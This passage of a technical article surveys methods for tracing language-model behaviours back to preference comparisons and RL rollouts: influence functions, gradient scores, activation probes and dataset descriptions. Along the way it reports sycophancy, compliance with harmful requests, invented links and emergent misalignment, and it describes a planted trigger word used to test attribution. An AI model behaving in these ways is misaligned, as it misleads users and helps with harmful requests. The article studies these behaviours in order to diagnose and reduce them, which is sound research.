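Each of those runs is expensive. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that most of its PPO runs took about 48 hours on 32 H800 chips, or 1,536 chip-hours. That is around 140 times the estimate for one DPO pass over OLMo 2's comparisons. Repeating such a run once for each of 378,000 comparisons, leaving that comparison out, would take 580 million chip-hours with one seed per comparison, or about $1.5 billion at $2.50 per chip-hour.

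Even that would not always give the exact answer, because people can be judging the model's replies while training is still under way. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected comparisons every week and gathered new ones on the latest version of the model before each round of training. Without an early comparison, the model would have written different replies for contractors to judge later, so an exact rerun would need new judgments from them.

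### Attribution within the latest batch

Hu and colleagues avoid the loop by explaining one round of training at a time. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of rollouts and training on it, so the data stays fixed within a round. They score each rollout's contribution to that round's update by how similar the gradient of its training objective is to the gradient of a target.

The target can be the log-probability of a particular reply, or a measure of whether the update makes better-than-average replies more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely.

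In the first group of the example, each of the three B rollouts raises the log-odds of B by 0.047, and each of the five A rollouts raises them by 0.019. The A rollouts have negative advantages, so training on them makes A less likely and therefore B more likely. They account for 40% of B's gain, but a search for rollouts that resemble the reply would miss them because none of them contains B.

Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern in small simulated games. Early in training, the rollouts with the highest scores for an action were those where the agent took that action with a positive advantage or took another action with a negative one. Later, the highest scores went to rollouts from similar situations. In a driving game, for example, the rollouts that most strengthened the agent's tendency to slow down behind another car were increasingly ones where it was also following a car. This helps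 explain how a behaviour forms, although the games are far simpler than language.

In their language experiment, the researchers used PPO to make GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, less toxic. The model wrote 30-token continuations of sentence openings, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. In each of 109 rounds, the researchers scored 256 rollouts and dropped those with negative scores, about half the batch.

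| Seconds per round | Standard PPO | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and scoring replies | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Forward pass | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Calculating influence | none | 2.2 |
| Updating the policy | 85.6 | 40.4 |
| Total | 88.2 | 45.3 |

Filtering nearly halved the time per round because updating the policy had taken 97% of it. The filtered runs also matched standard PPO's result after about a third of the rounds and 17% of the total time, then reached a higher reward. Toxicity also fell more on a different set of prompts, as measured by a different classifier.

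The method needs little compute to calculate the scores because it takes a few shortcuts. It uses only the policy from the start of each round, treats the Adam optimiser as plain gradient descent, and computes dot products without building the full gradients.

To check the scores, Hu and colleagues removed the negatively scored rollouts from a single round of several games and repeated that round from the same checkpoint. The agent usually did better than with the full batch, while removing a similar number at random usually made it worse. This supports using the scores as a guide to a single update. But they acknowledge that their method has no clear counterfactual interpretation, mainly because the policy generates the data that trains it. A developer could use the method to find which rollouts in round 50 pushed the policy towards a refusal, but not to determine whether the final model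 would have refused without them.

### Choosing rollouts for PPO

Shu and colleagues extended this approach to reasoning in April 2026. Their method, I-PPO, compares each rollout's gradient with the gradient from a set of worked solutions that people prefer. It discards rollouts that would push the policy away from those solutions and weights the others in proportion to their scores.

The researchers compared I-PPO with ordinary PPO on five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks in mathematics, physics and everyday social reasoning and rewards based on whether the final answer was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 55.7% of Llama 3 8B's replies were correct with ordinary PPO and 68.3% with I-PPO. The gap narrowed when they took the most common of eight answers, with ordinary PPO at 70.7% and I-PPO at 74.8%. I-PPO was significantly better in 36 of 45 combinations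 of model, dataset and measure.

Scoring took 0.12 seconds per rollout, or about a minute for a batch of 512, which made early steps slower than in ordinary PPO. Later in training, more rollouts had negative scores, so the updates became faster. Training stopped when no rollouts with positive scores remained.

Discarding half the rollouts at random worked less well, so the scores are informative. Some of the gain may still come from the worked solutions, since ordinary PPO used only the correctness of each answer. The reported errors come from five runs of each trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs.

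The discarded rollouts were more often flawed. Among mathematical rollouts from Llama 3 8B that had reached the right answer, GPT-4o found skipped steps in 27% of those with negative scores and 11% of those with positive scores. But it found no flaw of any kind in about 70% of the negatively scored ones, so a negative score is weak evidence that a particular rollout taught the model something bad.

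Shu and colleagues chose PPO because GRPO makes it harder to isolate the effect of one rollout. In the earlier group of five As and three Bs, removing one B lowers the average reward from 1.375 to 1.286, which raises the advantage of every remaining rollout by 0.089. A dot product with the deleted rollout's own gradient does not capture this change in the effect of the others.

*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) instead scores whole prompts, estimating how training on a prompt at a given checkpoint would change the expected reward on a test question. A developer can use these scores to choose prompts, but they do not distinguish between rollouts from the same prompt.

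### A planted behaviour with a known cause

Better performance after filtering does not prove that a method found the rollouts behind a particular behaviour. To test whether a method could find those rollouts, Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause. The test suite, BehaviorTrace, trains the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT".

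Ten supervised examples first gave the model a tendency to write QZXBT. GRPO then ran for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for an 8-point bonus, which they received if they contained QZXBT. A good attribution method should identify the rollouts that received the bonus.

Nautiyal used retraining to check that such rollouts cause the behaviour, in an earlier, closely matched experiment where the bonus applied throughout training. Retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the share of test prompts that produced QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect on any seed. With only 20 test prompts, a fall of 15 points is three prompts, but the contrast with random removal is convincing.

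The main experiment first used one gradient for each training step. Nautiyal ranked the rollouts by how closely their step's gradient matched the gradient of producing QZXBT, then took as many from the top of the ranking as had received the bonus. Around 40% of these had received the bonus, compared with about 9% by chance. Other gradient methods did about as well. Ranking steps only by the size of their gradient, without any reference to QZXBT, also did about as well, and it matched or beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds.

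GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, with rewards of +1 and −1, the size of a group's gradient cannot exceed a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. In a group of four, that standard deviation is 0 if all the rewards are the same, 0.87 if one differs and 1 if they split evenly. The planted bonus created differences in reward where there had been none, so the steps with the bonus had large gradients whatever behaviour it rewarded.

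Every method performed close to chance when Nautiyal looked only at early steps in which the policy had changed. This was inevitable because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient, so the methods had found the steps in which training happened but not the rollouts responsible.

### Gradients for individual rollouts

Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each rollout. The training logs held only hashes, short codes that can't be turned back into text, so this test used new replies generated from the checkpoint at step 100. It measured whether a method could rank replies containing QZXBT above others from the same group, using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

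By that checkpoint, between 82% and 93% of the replies contained QZXBT. Replies without it tended to have a low probability under the policy. Ranking replies by their average log-probability per token, which Nautiyal calls fluency, therefore worked at least as well as any gradient method. On seed 2, fluency had an AUC of 0.724, gradient size 0.721 and gradient direction 0.669. A high score for direction could just mean that the reply was typical of the policy.

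The table shows the results after a correction for fluency, along with a test on individual tokens.

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction, AUC | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size, AUC | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| QZXBT tokens, target from real replies, cosine | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
| QZXBT tokens, target from an artificial reply, cosine | −0.027 | 0.002 | −0.111 |

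Gradient size separated the replies on seed 0, direction did on seed 1, and both did on seed 2. No seed met the criterion Nautiyal had set in advance, that direction should clearly beat both chance and gradient size. Generating new replies from the same seed 1 checkpoint lowered the AUC for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from guessing, so a researcher who had generated only the first set of replies would have reported a success.

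The behaviour also varied. At the end of training, the three models produced QZXBT on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts, although only the seed differed.

One signal that held on all three seeds was that the gradient of the QZXBT tokens pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from QZXBT in real replies. Cosine similarity measures this match, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. A target built by putting QZXBT at the start of an artificial reply did not work, and on seed 2 it pointed the opposite way. So whether a search succeeds can depend on the context in which a developer measures the behaviour.

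Nautiyal suggests that scoring individual tokens may work better than scoring whole rollouts, where the gradient from a few relevant tokens is hard to detect among the rest. This is plausible, but the evidence is preliminary. Both gradients come from producing the same token, so some similarity is expected. The test also does not show that these scores can identify the rollouts whose removal would weaken the behaviour.

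### How much a small model can tell us

The experiment covers one small model, one algorithm and one made-up word, but some of its problems should appear at any model size. A single gradient per step cannot distinguish the rollouts within that step, and fluency will be misleading whenever nearly all replies show the behaviour.

The problem with gradient size may be milder in larger runs. Nautiyal's steps used four prompts with four rollouts each, so many steps could have no differences in reward. With hundreds of prompts per step, almost every step would have some. Nautiyal also notes that the mechanism is specific to the version of GRPO that divides advantages by their standard deviation. Ettinger and colleagues did not use that version for Olmo 3.

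It is less clear whether larger models would give steadier results. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning on programming problems had a standard deviation across three seeds of about 0.7 to 1 percentage point at 7 billion parameters, and 0.5 points or less at 32 billion. *MLToolBench* (2026) found a standard deviation of about 1 point or less for a 35-billion-parameter model. These results are much steadier than Nautiyal's 40% to 100%, but the rewards in these two papers measured accuracy directly.

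Other behaviours can vary a lot even in large models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds. The model always reasoned in Greek, as intended, but it failed to give an answer in the requested form between 3% and 41% of the time, depending on the seed. Developers often want to explain this kind of unintended habit. None of these three works measured whether attribution scores were stable, so their evidence on that question is only indirect.

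The planted word was also an unusually easy target. Nautiyal notes that searching for QZXBT and checking each rollout's advantage would have found nearly all the boosted rollouts without gradients. A habit like sycophancy has no such marker and may come from many rollouts with small effects. I would therefore distrust any attribution result for reinforcement learning that comes from one seed and one set of replies, at any scale. But the experiment doesn't show that attribution is impossible in larger models, and a developer could reduce some of the noise with little extra computation by generating more replies.

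### The missing connection between comparisons and the policy

A literature search up to December 2026 found no published method that traces a human comparison through both the reward model and the policy's training to a reply. The search did not thoroughly cover research on two-level optimisation, so one may exist there.

Each available method covers part of the chain. Min and colleagues stop at the reward model, as do Li and colleagues for PPO. Li and colleagues used one public 6-billion-parameter reward model to train four different policies. The policies affect the influence scores only through the replies that the reward model judges, so the scores don't reflect how each policy learned. Hu and colleagues, Shu and colleagues, and Nautiyal start further along the chain, with rewards from a classifier, an answer check or a planted bonus. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*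 (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the influence of stored experiences without leave-one-out retraining, but for agents outside language modelling.

Two other approaches come close. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) treats RLHF as two nested problems. The inner problem trains a policy on the current rewards, and the outer one adjusts the rewards to fit people's labels. This mathematically connects the reward model to the policy, but the paper uses the connection for training, not attribution. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) studies the opposite direction, in which the policy's replies become training data for the reward model. It estimates how training the reward model on a reply would change that reply's reward.

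Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give the most complete theoretical account in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which connects people's preferences to rewards and then to the policy across whole populations of comparisons. For prompts where the user holds a false belief, they take every pair of replies in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects them, and average the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing reply. If that average is positive and the reward model can fit the preferences exactly, agreeing replies get higher rewards on average, and a small amount of optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic.

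The average log-odds can be negative even if people usually prefer agreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer the agreeing reply in each of nine pairs, but only 1% do in a tenth. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is −0.09. The rewards would then favour correction. A developer who counted only which reply won each pair would predict the wrong change in behaviour.

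Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the ideal solution. With unlimited data, deleting one comparison changes nothing, so their result can explain why a habit spread but cannot identify which comparisons led to a particular reply.

The ideal solution does suggest a shortcut for individual comparisons. If a comparison changes the rewards slightly, then

change in log P(y) ≈ (1/β) × [change in y's reward − average change in reward over the policy's replies]

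In the earlier example with β equal to 1, deleting a comparison lowered B's reward from 2.0 to 1.9. B had a probability of 64.4%, so the average reward fell by 0.064. By the formula, B's log-probability falls by 0.036 and its probability by about 2.3 percentage points, which agrees with the exact calculation. An influence function could estimate the changes in reward, and a sample of the policy's replies could be used to estimate their average.

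This would take far less computation than following every update, but nobody seems to have tested it against retraining. It would also include the errors of the influence function and would not account for whatever the real policy failed to learn. For a run without a KL penalty, such as Olmo 3's, β is zero and the formula does not apply.

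## Cheaper attribution from activations and text

A layer's activations take up far less space than a gradient. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a layer produces 4,096 numbers per token, and averaging them over a reply's tokens gives 4,096 numbers for the whole reply. Storing one such average for each of OLMo 2's 378,000 comparisons would take up 3.1 gigabytes, compared with 5.3 petabytes for the gradients, and computing the activations takes only forward passes. Methods that use only text do not need the model.

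These methods find comparisons that resemble a behaviour, but those comparisons may not have caused it, because neither activations nor text show how training on a comparison would change the parameters.

### Subtracting one reply from another

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, whose work at Goodfire supplied several of the OLMo 2 figures above, start with a prompt that the model answers differently after preference training. The reference model reads the old reply and the new one. Subtracting the old reply's average activations from the new reply's gives a direction that represents the change in behaviour. The reference model then reads both replies in every comparison, and subtracting the rejected reply's activations from the chosen reply's gives each comparison a direction too. The last step ranks the comparisons by cosine similarity:

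similarity = (b · d) / (length of b × length of d)

Here b is the direction of the behaviour and d the direction of the comparison.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, which measured compliance, formality and length. Real activations rarely have such clear meanings. The old reply, a refusal, has activations (0, 2, 1). The new reply complies and has activations (4, 2, 4), so b is (4, 0, 3).

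| Comparison | d | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen reply complies, rejected reply refuses | (2, 0, 1) | 0.98 |
| Harmless question, chosen reply is longer | (0, 0, 3) | 0.60 |
| Harmless question, chosen reply is more formal | (0, 2, 0) | 0 |
| Chosen reply refuses, rejected reply complies | (−2, 0, −1) | −0.98 |

The second comparison is unrelated to harmful requests but still scores 0.60, because complying takes more words than refusing and b is therefore partly a direction for length. Averaging over more prompts would not remove the length component, since compliant replies are longer on nearly all of them.

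Cosine similarity also ignores the size of a difference. A comparison with d = (0.04, 0, 0.03) would score 1, the maximum, even though its two replies are almost the same. The score also has no counterpart to the factor 1 − p in DPO's gradient, which shrinks a comparison's effect once the policy has learned it.

### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

During DPO, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests that included an instruction about format, which its reference model refused. Both models refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the prompt also set a limit of 50 words, the reference model still refused every time, but the DPO model complied in 95 of 100 replies. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

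Nobody planted this behaviour, so it is an unusually realistic test. Real datasets do not list the examples responsible for each behaviour, which is why *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), for instance, tests attribution methods on harmful examples that the researchers added themselves.

To isolate the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri had the language model Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and attached one to three formatting instructions to each. They kept the 150 requests for which only the DPO model complied, and only when the instructions were present. They averaged the 150 behaviour directions to get their probe, then checked it by adding it to the reference model's activations while that model wrote. The reference model then complied far more often with harmful requests that carried a formatting instruction, but hardly more often with harmful requests alone, so the probe had captured the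 compliance and its dependence on formatting instructions.

In the top-ranked comparisons, the chosen reply complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected reply refused. One prompt asked for a comic trading card showing a real American football player in a humiliating scene. In the bottom-ranked comparisons, the chosen reply refused, sometimes for no good reason, as with a request for a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. Twenty language models wrote the replies, GPT-4o, not a person, graded them, and the highest-graded reply to each prompt became the chosen one.

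Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data, repeated DPO from the reference model and tested the results on 120 prompts from real chatbot users.

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked comparisons | 63% |
| Swap the labels of those 30,000 | 78% |
| Remove every comparison involving any of four source models | 84% |

This is much stronger evidence than a ranking alone because it shows what happens without the suspected comparisons. But it covers 30,000 comparisons together, and removing them still left 37% of the behaviour. When the researchers removed far fewer comparisons, the probe did worse than the two rival methods, so its very highest scores were not the most useful.

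Xiao and Aranguri take the result of swapping as a sign that many labels were wrong. But swapping could have more effect than removal even if every label were right, because it is a larger change. The content of the top-ranked comparisons is better evidence of mislabelling. Swapping slightly lowered the model's score on school mathematics, and both swapping and removal made it a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

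The 84% figure came from a much bigger cut, which dropped four of the 20 source models. If the models contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the comparisons, or 139,000. The choice of models was also unstable, since four ways of ranking the comparisons led to four different sets. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that scored each comparison against the 150 behaviour directions separately and kept the best match. The remaining source models may still have supplied comparisons that taught the same habit.

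### What the probe costs

One of the two rival methods was the adapter-based gradient ranking described earlier, which adapts a method called LESS. The other used a language model, GPT-5-mini, as a judge to rate the toxicity of every reply from 0 to 100. The researchers then ranked comparisons by the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's. Asking the judge to consider formatting instructions as well made no significant difference.

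A judge is the easiest of these methods to set up, because it needs only the text of the comparisons and a description of the behaviour. But it ranks the comparisons the same way for every model trained on them, even if one model learns the behaviour and another doesn't.

| Method | Cost of ranking 378,000 comparisons | Left out of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 12 H100-hours, about $30 | Finding the 150 prompts |
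| Gradients | 128 H100-hours, about $320 | Finding the same 150 prompts |
| Language-model judge | $500 in API fees | Choosing what to ask the judge |

Finding the 150 prompts required generating 3.2 million replies and scoring them all with GPT-5-mini. For each of the 8,000 requests, each model wrote 100 replies with the formatting instructions and 100 without. The judge's ranking covered 756,000 replies and cost $500. At the same price per reply, scoring 3.2 million would cost about $2,100, not including the computation needed to write them.

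The comparison with gradients is still fair because the gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the comparison with the judge is unfair because, for a single question, the probe probably cost several times as much in total. A developer could reduce this cost by sampling fewer replies per prompt, and one who had already found suitable prompts through ordinary testing would spend little beyond the $30.

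Confirming a cause takes extra compute for all three methods. One DPO run takes about 11 H100-hours by the earlier estimate, nearly as much as the probe's ranking. Testing both removal and swapping of data at three sizes for each method takes 18 runs, or around 200 H100-hours. The runs also require the original data and the checkpoint from before DPO. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, argues that open models are valuable because researchers can change one part of the training and measure the effect instead of guessing at it.

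### From an influence function to a probe

There is also a theoretical case for probes. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how to get from an influence function to a probe by simplifying it step by step. They first replace the output that the influence function explains. Instead of the probability of one reply, they use v · a, which measures how strongly the activations a express a concept with direction v. The score of a training example is then, up to sign,

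∇(v · a) · H⁻¹ ∇loss

This still needs gradients and curvature, and Kowal and colleagues call it Concept Influence. They then simplify it as follows:

1. Replace H with the identity matrix, as in gradient similarity.
2. Rewrite the dot product of the two gradients as v · M g. Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations instead of the parameters. The matrix M describes how an update that shifts the activations on the training example also shifts them on the test prompt. Replace M with the identity matrix too, which leaves v · g.
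3. Replace g with a difference in activations: those of the training reply minus those of the reply the model would have written itself.
4. Leave out the model's own reply, so that the score is just v · (activations of the training reply).

The third step gives a score called projection difference, and the fourth gives a simpler one called vector filter. Xiao and Aranguri's score is close to projection difference but uses the rejected reply in place of the model's own. This suits DPO, whose gradient also subtracts a term for the rejected reply from one for the chosen reply.

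Kowal and colleagues call these scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but their derivation doesn't limit the error from replacing H and M, so the error may not be small or predictable. Suppose v is (1, 0) and a training example pushes the activations only along (0, 1). With M as the identity matrix, the example's score is zero. If an update along the second direction also moves the activations half as much along the first, the score should be 0.5. Gradient similarity missed the link between length and flattery because of the same kind of mistake. The third step also rests on plausibility, since a gradient and a difference in activations can point in different directions.

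The derivation does explain what a probe leaves out, and the savings are large. Kowal and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 training examples.

| Method | Seconds | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 | 20.4 times |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2 times |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | about the same |
| Influence function | 1,161 | 1 |

The 20-fold speed-up therefore applies only to the crudest score. Projection difference is slower because the model has to write a reply to every training prompt. Comparisons already come with a second reply, so reading both should take about twice as long as the vector filter. Scoring them this way would be ten times as fast as using an influence function, close to the ratio of 12 to 128 H100-hours for OLMo 2. The timings don't include calculating the inverse curvature, so the true gap is wider.

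To test the scores, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They removed the examples with the highest scores, trained again and measured how "evil" or sycophantic the model's replies were. Concept Influence worked best. The two scores that need less compute beat ordinary influence functions when the training examples resembled the test questions, as with the medical advice.

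They did much worse on a dataset of faulty solutions to school mathematics problems, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the bad examples. A wrong sum does not look evil, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse. A developer who relies on probes could miss any training example that causes a behavior without resembling it.

The score that takes the least compute did best in a test on real data, a set of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of them raised its harmfulness score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest raised it only to 0.8, with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. These differences are small on a 100-point scale. All the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they give little evidence of how well the approximation holds for comparisons.

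### A reply as a mixture of comparisons

Probes describe a habit, usually averaged over many prompts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, start from one unsatisfactory reply and look for the comparisons behind its high reward. Their method, published in December 2025, relies on the fact that most reward models end in a linear layer. A reply's reward is then a weighted sum of the numbers that enter this layer, which they call the reply's features. A comparison's features are those of the chosen reply minus those of the rejected one. The method tries to write the reply as a mixture of comparisons:

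reply's features = w₁ × (comparison 1's features) + w₂ × (comparison 2's features) + …

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The reply's reward is then the average of those comparisons' reward gaps between chosen and rejected replies, with the same weights. Training the reward model widens these gaps, so such a reply should also have a high reward.

Take a reply with features (0.4, 0.6) and a reward model that multiplies the first feature by 2 and the second by 1. The reply's reward is 1.4. At least two mixtures of comparisons reproduce it exactly:

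| Mixture | Features of the comparisons | Reward gaps | Mixed reward | Total distance from the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% P, 60% Q | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1.4 | 1.41 |
| 50% R, 50% S | (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8) | 1.6 and 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.57 |

The method chooses the set of comparisons with the smallest total distance from the reply, which here is R and S. If no mixture matches the reply, the method explains the nearest point that a mixture can reach.

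Finding the best set exactly means searching through all possible sets. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 44,800 comparisons, for which the number of possible sets has 13,487 digits. They classify the problem as NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the number of comparisons. Their practical version adds comparisons one at a time, from nearest to farthest, until some mixture works. Its worst-case time grows with the number of comparisons to the power of 4.5, so doubling the data could multiply the time by 23. It usually stops long before adding every comparison, but the set it finds may not be the best one.

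In one example, a user asked what to wear to look professional at a job interview at a relaxed coffee shop. The model suggested leggings and a cropped jacket. The search found a comparison in which someone had asked for comfortable, casual trousers and the chosen reply recommended leggings. Leggings are poor advice for an interview, but they were a reasonable answer to that request, so deleting the comparison might make the model worse at answering questions about casual clothes.

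For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to summarise posts, the method selected 847 comparisons to explain roughly 121 unsatisfactory replies. The researchers made the reward model unlearn the selected comparisons by reversing the usual training step, then fine-tuned the policy on the new rewards. Across four combinations of model and data, GPT-4 preferred the new reply to the old one for 73% to 81% of the prompts that had produced unsatisfactory replies.

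Liu, Xu and colleagues present this as evidence that the explanations were correct. But the test compares the new policy only with the old one, not with a policy that had unlearned the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. Some of the gain could come from further training on the prompts where the policy had done badly. The equation does not show that the explanations were correct either, because it depends only on the features of R and S and would hold equally well if the reward model had never trained on them. An exact mixture describes how the reward model scores a reply without showing where the score came from.

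### Putting a whole dataset into words

Other methods describe what a preference dataset rewards overall, rather than looking at individual comparisons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025) prompts a language model to compress a dataset into a short list of written principles. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) finds patterns in the data first and uses a language model only to name them. In the paper's tests, this method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

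Movva and colleagues use an embedding model to turn each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They subtract one reply's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network learns to rebuild each difference from about four features in a fixed set of 32. GPT-5 is given five comparisons in which a feature is strong and generates a description of how the replies differ, such as "refuses user's request". A smaller model then applies the description to new comparisons, and the researchers drop any feature whose description does not fit. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

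Across seven datasets, predictions based on the features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a trained reward model did. On LMArena, where members of the public vote on chatbot replies, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. When one reply correctly refused a toxic request and the other complied, voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Annotators for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data had the opposite preference, so a developer who mixed the two datasets would train a model on contradictory preferences.

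Movva and colleagues tested this finding by flipping the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest, then training a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the result. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, the model's accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tests. A small, describable group of votes therefore had a large effect on the reward model. The researchers did not train a policy on the new rewards.

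Most of the descriptions haven't been tested this way, and they can mislead. In another dataset, Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-wing. After reading the comparisons, the researchers thought the more likely reason was that sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature that isn't the reason for people's choices, so a reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability, including on prompts where it matters.

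### Predicting what a model will learn

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe the data using features from inside the model they are about to train, whereas a description based on a separate embedding model is the same whichever model trains on the data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on demonstrations, trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations and grouped features that tend to occur together. They then took Dolci, the set of about 260,000 comparisons used to train Olmo 3, and measured which groups were stronger in the chosen replies than in the rejected ones. They used these differences to predict what DPO would strengthen or weaken.

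When checked against the model's replies after DPO, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed (an R² of 0.9). A strong relationship is not surprising, because DPO is designed to favour whatever distinguishes chosen replies from rejected ones, but measuring it before training is useful. Predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt did less well, with an R² of 0.58. Many of those kinds made up about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 comparisons.

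The narrower predictions pointed to habits that a developer would be unlikely to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a companion article by the same team, describes a model that began to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics and invent web links when asked about sensitive topics. Another group of comparisons rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. In each case, the method traces the habit to the comparisons that appear to teach it.

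Acting on those comparisons was harder than finding them. To counter the broad loss of refusals, the researchers subtracted a score for the unwanted concept from the reward during training. This made several models with up to 70 billion parameters refuse more harmful requests while keeping much of their improvement in general abilities. Of four habits tied to particular prompts, only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. In other work, filtering with probes failed to remove sycophancy.

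The fan fiction shows one reason. Bhalla and colleagues deleted the comparisons that matched its typical wording, but DPO still strengthened the habit. They found a much larger group of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data. The deleted comparisons had rewarded something the model could already do, and the remaining ones could apparently reward it indirectly. In a separate experiment on formatting, training against one feature, such as bold text, often reduced others, such as tables and emoji. A label that names one concept may therefore cover several that the model learns together.

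### What remains unexplained about a single reply

Suppose a model trained on LMArena votes complies with a harmful request. The dataset's preference against refusals explains this only in general terms and doesn't identify which votes, if any, affected this reply. The explanation applies equally to every comparison with a strong refusal feature, including those that had no effect because the model had already learned from similar ones.

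A probe can start from the difference between a single reply and one from the reference model. But the two replies will also differ in topic, wording and other ways. If the behaviour contributes a component of length 1 to the difference and everything else contributes a random component of length 2, the cosine similarity between the measured direction and the behaviour's true direction would be about 0.45. Averaging over 150 prompts would raise it to 0.99, but the result would describe a habit shared across the prompts rather than the particular reply.

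The scores also have no natural unit, unlike an influence function's estimates. The highest similarity among the top-ranked OLMo 2 comparisons was 0.59, which does not convert into percentage points or show whether the reply would have been different without the comparison.

Xiao and Aranguri also tried matching individual prompts to individual comparisons, without choosing a behaviour in advance. When they clustered the similarities, they found two groups of harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. In one group, the matching comparisons rewarded compliance, as expected. In the other, the chosen replies had refused and the rejected ones had complied, so those comparisons should have taught the model to refuse.

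## When no small set of comparisons is responsible

Searching for the comparisons behind a habit assumes that preference training caused the habit and that a small share of the comparisons is responsible for most of it. Both assumptions were roughly true of OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests, which began during DPO and fell by 63% after Xiao and Aranguri removed 8% of the comparisons. Research from 2026 describes other habits for which one of these assumptions seems to be false.

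A diffuse cause is a training signal spread so thinly over the data that removing any small part of the data changes little. Each comparison adds a little and none is enough on its own, unlike a case where either of two duplicate comparisons would have been enough.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The clearest case involves preference data. Blank and colleagues studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that answers directly. They chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly, then pushed back with 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that the textbook gives a different answer. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 32% after DPO and 33% after the final reinforcement learning stage.

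Nothing in the comparisons obviously teaches this. Only 4% of them contain more than one turn, and a scan of those found just 11 in which a user corrects a fact. In these, both replies do what the user asks and the chosen one is simply better. A language-model judge also scored how strongly every reply endorsed the user's view, and about 6% of chosen replies and about 6% of rejected ones showed agreement. When only one of the two replies accepted a false premise, that reply was chosen just 10.6% of the time. The comparisons therefore appear to favor correcting users. This counts against the simplest explanation, in which agreeing replies earn higher rewards on average, as in the theory by Shapira and colleagues.

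The labels still matter a great deal. In half of the comparisons, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen reply and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Training on that half alone raised the rate to 38%, while training on it with the labels reversed lowered the rate to 0.6%. The reversal also lowered the model's accuracy on the full set of questions from 56% to 39%, so the 0.6% is hard to interpret by itself.

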